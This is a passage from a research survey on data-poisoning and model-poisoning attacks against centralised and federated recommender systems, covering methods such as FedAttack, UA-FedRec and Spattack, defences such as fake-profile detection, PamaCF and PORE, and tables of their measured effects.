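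Honest devices usually pick negatives at random. Some training methods instead use "hard" negatives, items the model scores highly although the user has not chosen them, because training on them helps the model make finer distinctions. Taking this to an extreme does harm, because many of the hardest negatives are items the user would like but has not yet seen.

FedAttack uses that extreme deliberately. Each malicious device:

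1. computes an embedding from an ordinary user's history;
2. labels the items closest to that embedding as negatives;
3. labels the items furthest from it as positives;
4. pairs them at random, trains in the ordinary way and sends the update.

For a horror fan, the device would teach the model that the fan dislikes the best horror films and loves the least suitable musicals.

Such pairs pull hard on the model. The strength of the pull is 1 − σ(score of the positive − score of the negative). An honest pair with scores of 3 and 0 has a pull of 0.05, while a FedAttack pair with scores of −3 and 3 has a pull of almost 1, about 20 times as strong. But strength alone can't explain the attack's success. Swapping the labels of the honest pair gives a pull of 0.95, yet an attack that only swaps labels did much worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the effects of hard samples accumulate across devices,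 while random noise tends to cancel out.

The table shows the share of honest users whose hidden last item appeared in their top five recommendations. Neural collaborative filtering is a family of models that includes neural matrix factorization, and BERT4Rec is a sequential recommender.

| Victim and data | No attack | 1% malicious | 2% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collaborative filtering, MovieLens 1M | 0.0135 | 0.0124 | 0.0116 | 0.0109 |
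| Neural collaborative filtering, beauty | 0.0125 | 0.0112 | 0.0107 | 0.0098 |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens 1M | 0.0550 | 0.0511 | 0.0484 | 0.0459 |
| BERT4Rec, beauty | 0.0159 | 0.0137 | 0.0132 | 0.0122 |

With 1% malicious devices, accuracy fell by 7–14%, around twice as much as under the best rival attack. With 5%, it fell by 17–23%. Some of the absolute changes are small because the recommender was already poor. On MovieLens, neural collaborative filtering made a correct suggestion to only about 80 of 6,000 people before the attack, and to about seven fewer after the 1% attack.

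FedAttack requires ordinary user histories, which Wu and colleagues suppose could come from hacked devices, and a large list of items. It still worked well when the list covered 60% of the catalogue. The attacker does not need to know other users' data or how the server combines the updates. The attack is tailored because each device uses the model's current embeddings to choose its false examples, so a different model would have produced different false data.

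### Distorting a news recommender's sense of similarity

*UA-FedRec* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2022) attacks federated news recommenders by falsifying the updates themselves. A news recommender has to suggest articles that hardly anyone has read yet, so it computes an article's embedding from its title instead of learning one for each article. It then computes a user's embedding from the articles they have clicked.

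The attack changes three things:

- **Articles.** The malicious devices find each article's nearest and furthest neighbours among the embeddings, then train the model to separate the nearest and bring the furthest together. Two articles about video games drift apart, while one of them moves closer to an article about Ukraine.
- **Users.** The devices estimate the average honest update to each parameter of the user model and move it in the opposite direction by up to four standard deviations. If honest updates average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a device using three standard deviations would send −0.07.
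- **Weight.** The server gives more weight to devices that report more training examples, so the malicious ones exaggerate. On one dataset, honest devices had 3.14 examples on average, and the malicious ones claimed 12. This gave 1% of the devices nearly 4% of the total weight.

The devices also keep the article update within a plausible size, so that it does not stand out from honest ones.

Yi and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores an article the user clicked higher than one they didn't. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. They tested two recommenders, NRMS and LSTUR, on click records from Microsoft's news website (MIND) and news app (Feeds). The table shows AUC when 1% of devices are malicious. The "general attack" column gives the AUC under the better of two attacks designed for any kind of federated learning.

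| Victim and data | No attack | FedAttack | General attack | UA-FedRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS, MIND | 66.73 | 66.65 | 59.52 | 55.81 |
| LSTUR, MIND | 66.67 | 66.87 | 63.56 | 54.33 |
| NRMS, Feeds | 65.05 | 65.04 | 61.04 | 58.96 |
| LSTUR, Feeds | 65.17 | 65.10 | 61.81 | 59.36 |

Random guessing scores 50%, so UA-FedRec removed about two thirds to three quarters of the recommenders' advantage over guessing on MIND, and almost 40% on Feeds. An attacker who knew the titles of only a tenth of the articles did nearly as well on MIND, reducing NRMS to 56.02%. Distorting the articles mattered more than distorting the users, since the attack became only a little weaker when Yi and colleagues left out the user step.

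UA-FedRec reduced accuracy 1.5 to 4 times as much as the better general attack, which is the best support for the claim that tailoring increases general damage. However, it exploits the way news recommenders work in general rather than the specific design of NRMS or LSTUR, and the same method worked on both.

FedAttack had almost no effect here. Yi and colleagues say it works only on recommenders that learn a separate embedding for each item. So a degrading attack, like a promoting one, can lose its strength on a recommender that isn't built the way the attack requires.

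The results don't show that fake accounts could do similar damage to an ordinary, centralised recommender, because a fake account can submit only ratings or clicks, while a malicious device can send any model update. Poisoning the model directly gives the attacker more power even without tailoring, since the general attacks did far more harm than swapping labels, which barely changed the AUC.

*A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) discusses FedAttack and FRecAttack², two attacks intended to degrade federated recommenders. FRecAttack² takes into account the interplay between users and items. Other recent attacks on federated systems aim to promote items without reducing overall accuracy.

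### What average accuracy hides

An accuracy test of this kind checks one hidden item per person, so it barely measures the loss of other items that an attack pushes out. *Spattack* gives an example from MovieLens 1M. With about six malicious devices among 6,040 users, three older promotion attacks got the target into everybody's top ten, but the share of users whose hidden item appeared in their top ten fell only from 7.83% to 7.15%, or from 473 people to 432.

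All three attacks reduced accuracy to nearly identical levels, which suggests that the harm came mainly from the target film taking a place in each list. The target took roughly 6,000 places from other films, but only 41 of those losses affected the accuracy figure. If the films were products, their sellers would have lost all 6,000 appearances.

Accuracy can fall by more than the loss of one place in the recommendation list would explain. On Steam games, one of the same attacks cut correct suggestions from 299 to 240, a loss of 20%.

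An average can also hide an attack on a small group. Spattack, the new attack in that paper, aims at people who have all chosen certain items, such as older customers who buy medication and walking canes. The malicious devices simulate both members of this group and other users, then train the model to recommend the target item only to the group.

On Steam, the target reached the top five recommendations of everyone in the chosen group but only 6% of other users. Judging by the published percentages, the group had about 61 of the 3,753 users. The number of correct recommendations across all users fell from 299 to 295. Even if the group had lost every correct recommendation, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 2%, assuming the model had been as accurate for the group as for everyone else. To notice such harm, an operator would have to measure accuracy separately for each group,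 without knowing which one the attacker had chosen.

Accuracy is an even poorer measure of trust. Li and colleagues write that poisoning harms a recommender's credibility and could lead to significant economic loss, but they measured neither. Tests on recorded behaviour cannot measure either, because they check whether the model predicts a choice somebody has already made. They cannot show whether a customer who keeps seeing a poor product would buy it, ignore it or stop using the recommendations.

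## Do detection and robust training stop both kinds?

Published defences weaken both kinds of attack, but none of them reliably stops either. A promotion attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so an operator can't rely on a drop in accuracy to reveal it. The operator can instead find the fake accounts and remove them before training, or train the recommender so that a few accounts have less effect on it.

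### What gives a fake profile away

Williams and colleagues expect a fake profile to differ from a real one in its rating of the target and in the spread of its ratings of the fillers. An attacker rarely knows every rating in the system, so invented ratings tend to depart from real patterns. One common measure, rating deviation from mean agreement, is

For each item a user rated, the formula divides the absolute difference between the user's rating and the item's average rating by the number of ratings the item has. It then averages the results over all the items the user rated.

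Dividing by the number of ratings gives more weight to disagreements about items with few ratings. A 5 for a film that averages 3 adds 0.02 to the sum if the film has 100 ratings, but 0.4 if it has five. Another measure is the gap between a user's top ratings and the average of the rest. A segment attack profile made up of 5s and 1s has a gap of 4, the largest possible.

A large attack can be harder to detect with the first measure, because the fake ratings change the item's average. Suppose a film has five real ratings that average 3. If five fake users rate it 5, its average rises to 4 and each fake rating adds 0.1 to its user's sum. With 47 fake users, the average rises to 4.8 and each fake rating adds only 0.004.

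Fake users also resemble one another, since they all rate the same target and often share fillers, such as the best-sellers in a bandwagon attack. Some detectors therefore group similar users and remove suspicious groups. Others use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns of taste that explain most of the variation in ratings. One version flags the users whose ratings fit those patterns least. Random ratings fit the patterns badly, but an AUSH profile fits well because most of its ratings are copied from a real user.

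Neither method needs labelled examples of fake users, but both can flag real people with unusual tastes. A supervised detector needs labelled examples to learn which combinations of measures separate fake users from real ones.

### A detector that knew the attack

Fang and colleagues tested a supervised detector against hand-made attacks and their own random-walk attack. For each attack, they trained the detector on 150 real users and 150 fake users generated by that attack. The detector classified each account by comparing five measures of its ratings with those of the most similar training users. This setup favours the operator, who would not normally know the attacker's method.

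They then removed the flagged accounts and recomputed the recommendations. The table shows the share of fake users the detector missed, and HR@10 for random targets before and after filtering.

| Data | Attack size | Missed, average attack | Missed, random-walk attack | HR@10, best agnostic attack | HR@10, random-walk attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 1% | 23% | 39% | 0.0030 → 0 | 0.0069 → 0.0024 |
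| | 3% | 46% | 46% | 0.0038 → 0.0014 | 0.0134 → 0.0066 |
| | 5% | 41% | 42% | 0.0052 → 0.0032 | 0.0168 → 0.0109 |
| Amazon video | 1% | 29% | 22% | 0.0397 → 0.0098 | 0.0625 → 0.0197 |
| | 3% | 38% | 34% | 0.1472 → 0.0891 | 0.1828 → 0.1028 |
| | 5% | 55% | 50% | 0.2775 → 0.1530 | 0.2966 → 0.1788 |

Fang and colleagues say in their summary that the detector missed 20% to 50% of fake users, though their full results range from 0% to 55%. The tailored profiles were harder to detect in the smallest attacks on MovieLens, but slightly easier on the video data. The differences are probably small because the detector mainly measures ratings, and the tailored attack draws its ratings in the same way as the average attack. It differs in its choice of fillers.

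The tailored attack remained more effective than the best agnostic attack after filtering, and in five of the six comparisons it lost a smaller share of its hit ratio. Some of the drop in hit ratio on MovieLens was unrelated to catching fake users, because the hit ratio without an attack also fell, from 0.0022 to 0.

False alarms are a serious drawback. The detector wrongly flagged about 5% of real users on MovieLens and 7% on the video data. In the 3% attack on MovieLens, it caught about 15 of the 28 tailored fake users and flagged about 46 real people. Fang and colleagues suggest that a service could show popular items to the people it excludes.

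The ratio of false alarms to fake accounts rises as attacks get smaller. Mao and colleagues attacked MovieLens 1M with only three fake accounts, and a detector with the same false-alarm rate would flag about 290 of the dataset's real users.

### Attacks the detector was not trained on

Williams and colleagues trained their detector on segment attacks and tested it on other segment attacks, so their good results don't show that it would recognise a different kind. In a later comparison, *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024), two detectors trained on random attacks worked well against random attacks, but one of them, GraphRfi, was much less effective against other kinds.

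GraphRfi combines a recommender with a supervised fraud detector. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) presents an optimised attack, MetaC, that defeats it. The paper attributes the weakness to the detector's reliance on correct labels, which are hard to get in practice. If some fake users are labelled as real, the detector learns to accept others like them. The paper also proposes a defence, PDR, which treats the labels as uncertain.

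Williams and colleagues argued that detection helps even when attackers evade it. More realistic profiles are less biased, so each has less effect. The attacker therefore needs more of them, which makes the attack conspicuous. This is plausible for hand-made profiles, but a tailored attack can make realistic profiles more effective by choosing better filler items.

### Training the recommender to resist

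The operator can also keep every account and change how the model is trained. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021) proposed adversarial poisoning training (APT), in which the operator adds its own fake users and chooses their ratings to reduce the model's error on the existing data.

The one-factor example of matrix factorization shows why this can work. With a penalty L of 1 and one real rating of 2, a fake user with a factor of 1.07 raised the target's predicted rating from 1.00 to 2.34. If the operator has already added ten helpful users with a factor of 1 who rate the target 2, the prediction without an attack is 1.83, which is closer to the real rating, and the same attack raises it only to 2.08. But the operator must choose the helpful ratings using data that may already contain the attack.

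Another approach, adversarial training, changes the model's parameters instead of its data. At each step, the operator looks for a small change to the embeddings that makes the recommendations worse, then trains the model to do well despite it. The training loss is

T(θ) + λ × T(θ + Δ),

where T is the ordinary training loss, θ the embeddings, λ a weight, and Δ the most harmful change within a size limit. The sharpness-aware attack uses the same idea for the opposite purpose.

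An earlier version, APR, has one size limit for everyone. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, argue that users with longer embeddings can tolerate larger changes, and that larger changes help until they exceed what a user can tolerate. Their method, PamaCF, sets the limit for each user at

ρ × σ((length of the user's embedding − average length) / average length),

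where ρ is a constant and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A user with an embedding of average length gets a limit of 0.50ρ, one with twice the average length gets 0.73ρ, and one with half gets 0.38ρ.

Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified recommender with one item, that adversarial training gives a lower error than ordinary training after the same number of passes through the data. Part of this advantage is just faster training, because even with the perturbation Δ set to zero, the loss is (1 + λ) times the ordinary loss T(θ), which has the same effect as taking larger steps.

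The experiments are better evidence. The table shows the percentage of users whose top 50 recommendations included an unpopular target item when the victim system used matrix factorization. DP is an optimised attack, like RevAdv. "Denoising" means removing clicks that look like noise.

| Defence | Gowalla, random | Gowalla, bandwagon | Gowalla, DP | Gowalla, RevAdv | Yelp, random | Yelp, bandwagon | Yelp, DP | Yelp, RevAdv |
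|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.223 | 0.153 |
| Denoising | 0.200 | 0.165 | 0.292 | 0.355 | 0.108 | 0.181 | 0.376 | 0.331 |
| GraphRfi | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.206 | 0.032 | 0.058 | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| APR | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.185 | 0.098 |
| PamaCF | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.135 | 0.045 |

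PamaCF reduced the hit ratio for both kinds of attack, by 47% to 71% for the hand-made ones and by 39% to 90% for the optimised ones. It also made recommendations more accurate. On Gowalla with no attack, the share of users' held-out items that appeared in the top 20 rose from 11.35% to 13.48%.

The other defences were less consistent. On Gowalla, APR cut the DP attack's hit ratio by 83% but did not reduce the hit ratios of the other three attacks. GraphRfi did not help there even against random profiles, in contrast to the results in *Improving the Shortest Plank*. Denoising made all eight attacks more successful.

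The attackers in these tests had no access to the defended model, so the results don't show how well PamaCF would withstand an attack computed against it.

### How much do small reductions mean?

In 2026, Xie and colleagues tested a PCA-based detector, APT and PamaCF against several tailored attacks on MovieLens 1M. The table shows HR@10 for RevAdv with and without SharpAP, the sharpness-aware method.

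| Victim and attack | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, RevAdv | 0.0125 | 0.0121 | 0.0113 | 0.0119 |
| BPR, RevAdv with SharpAP | 0.0181 | 0.0162 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 |
| LightGCN, RevAdv | 0.0186 | 0.0184 | 0.0170 | 0.0167 |
| LightGCN, RevAdv with SharpAP | 0.0259 | 0.0241 | 0.0253 | 0.0216 |

On BPR, PamaCF reduced RevAdv's hit ratio (HR@10) by 0.0006, or about four of 6,014 people, which could easily be chance. Xie and colleagues do not report how much these results varied, but RevAdv's HR@20 on BPR varied by about 0.003 between runs. If that is a standard deviation, an average over ten runs is still uncertain by about 0.001. HR@10 may vary less, but probably not enough to make a difference of 0.0006 reliable. PamaCF's effect on the stronger attack, 0.0035 or about 21 people, is more likely to be real.

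RevAdv also had only a small effect for a defence to remove. In Xie and colleagues' main experiment, it raised HR@10 on BPR by 16%, which implies a starting value of about 0.0108. RevAdv therefore added only about 0.0017, and PamaCF removed a third of that. With SharpAP, the attack added about 0.0073, and PamaCF removed nearly half.

Even these shares are uncertain, because a defence can change how often the recommender shows the targets when there is no attack, and Xie and colleagues do not report the defended recommenders' hit ratios for that case.

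On both victim models, RevAdv with SharpAP did better against every defence than RevAdv alone did with no defence. Xie and colleagues suggest that SharpAP makes fake users harder to detect, because a plot of LightGCN's user embeddings shows RevAdv's fake users in tight clusters and SharpAP's scattered among real users. But on both models, the PCA detector reduced the hit ratio by a larger share with SharpAP than without it.

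This test included no agnostic attacks, so it can't show whether the defences work better against one kind than the other.

### A guarantee against any fake ratings

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, tried to end the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. Their method makes a recommender provably robust to a limited number of fake users, whatever ratings those users submit:

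1. Draw many random subsets of users, with the same number of users in each.
2. Train a separate recommender on each subset, using any algorithm.
3. For each user, let every recommender trained on a subset that includes them vote for one item (or a few).
4. Recommend the N items with the most votes.

A fake user can affect only the recommenders trained on subsets that include it. At least r of a user's N recommended items are guaranteed to stay in the list if there are at most e fake users.

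For example, MovieLens 100K has 943 real users. By the method's default settings for this dataset, each subset has 200 users, each recommender casts one vote per user, and each user gets ten recommendations. Suppose that M of the possible subsets include Alice. Adding one fake user leaves those M subsets unchanged and creates another 0.27M that include both Alice and the fake user. In the worst case, the attacker controls all the new votes.

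To push one of r items out of Alice's top ten, the attacker must get at least 11 − r other items above it. If the original votes are split equally among eight items, each has 0.125M. The attacker must raise three other items above one of these, but 0.27M votes split three ways is only 0.09M each, so all eight stay in the list. With nine items, each has 0.111M votes and the attacker needs to raise only two others, which can get 0.134M each, so the guarantee fails.

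The table repeats this calculation with more fake users. Its values are the highest the formula could guarantee with these settings, because real recommenders spread their votes over more items.

| Fake users | Most of the ten recommendations that can be guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 |

The guarantee therefore disappears at an attack size of just over 1%. Smaller subsets extend the guarantee to larger attacks because each is less likely to include a fake user, but Jia and colleagues say smaller subsets also make the recommender less accurate.

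The guarantee covers model-agnostic and tailored attacks equally, because the proof depends only on how many subsets contain fake users, not on how the attacker chose the ratings. It holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and rates every item.

However, this guarantee limits general damage, not promotion. If eight of Alice's ten recommendations are guaranteed to stay, the target can still take one of the other two places, and this could happen to every user. Only a guarantee that all ten stay would keep the target out, which is impossible with these settings even against one fake user. Jia and colleagues leave a limit on promotion to future work.

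The method reduces accuracy only slightly. The table shows accuracy without an attack, measured as the share of the top ten recommendations that the user had rated in held-out data.

| Data | Algorithm | One model | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | Item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| | BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| MovieLens 1M | Item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| | BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 |

These results used subsets of 300 users on the smaller dataset and 1,000 on the larger, while the default sizes for the guarantees were 200 and 500. Jia and colleagues report that subset size has little effect on accuracy when there is no attack.

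PORE requires much more computation than training a single recommender. By default, it trains 100,000 recommenders, although they can be trained in parallel. On MovieLens 100K, they process about 21,000 times as many user profiles as a single model trained on all users. Far fewer would give good recommendations, but the operator has to estimate each item's share of the votes, and using more recommenders makes those estimates more precise, which allows a stronger guarantee. For a dataset of ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues reduced the number to 1,000.

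Calculating r also requires clean data, so an operator whose data already contains fake users can't be sure how strong the guarantee is.

### Does it help to change or mix models?

Changing the model can remove much of the advantage of an attack tailored to the old one, but not the effect that any fake users would have. Fang and colleagues' attack, designed for a random-walk recommender, did little better than hand-made attacks when used against matrix factorization. Changing the model can also make the system more vulnerable. On their sparse video data, even random profiles did far better against matrix factorization than against the random-walk recommender.

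Some models resist known attacks better than others. Williams and colleagues tested a recommender that uses probabilistic latent semantic analysis to sort users into 30 overlapping groups, then compares each person with the groups instead of with individual profiles. A small segment attack affected it less than an item-based recommender. Beyond an attack size of 5%, the effect stopped growing, while on the item-based recommender it kept growing.

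But item-based recommenders had seemed resistant until Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack for them. The new model might also be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, train three recommenders together. When two of them predict the same rating for an item that a user has not rated, that prediction becomes extra training data for the third. The extra data reduces the share of false ratings in each model's training data without deleting real users. The method assumes that fake users do not mislead two models in the same way.

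Wang and colleagues also designed an attack on this defence. In each round, the attacker trains the three recommenders together, as the operator would, then adjusts the fake profiles to work against them. They report that this attack was a greater threat than the same attack designed without the defence in mind. They suggest that existing attacks look weak against defences partly because their designers assumed an undefended recommender.

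An attacker can therefore tailor false data to a mixture of models as well as to a single model, if they can train a similar mixture. PORE's guarantee does not depend on keeping the mixture secret. It would still hold if the operator randomly chose a different algorithm for each subset, though Jia and colleagues tested only one algorithm at a time.
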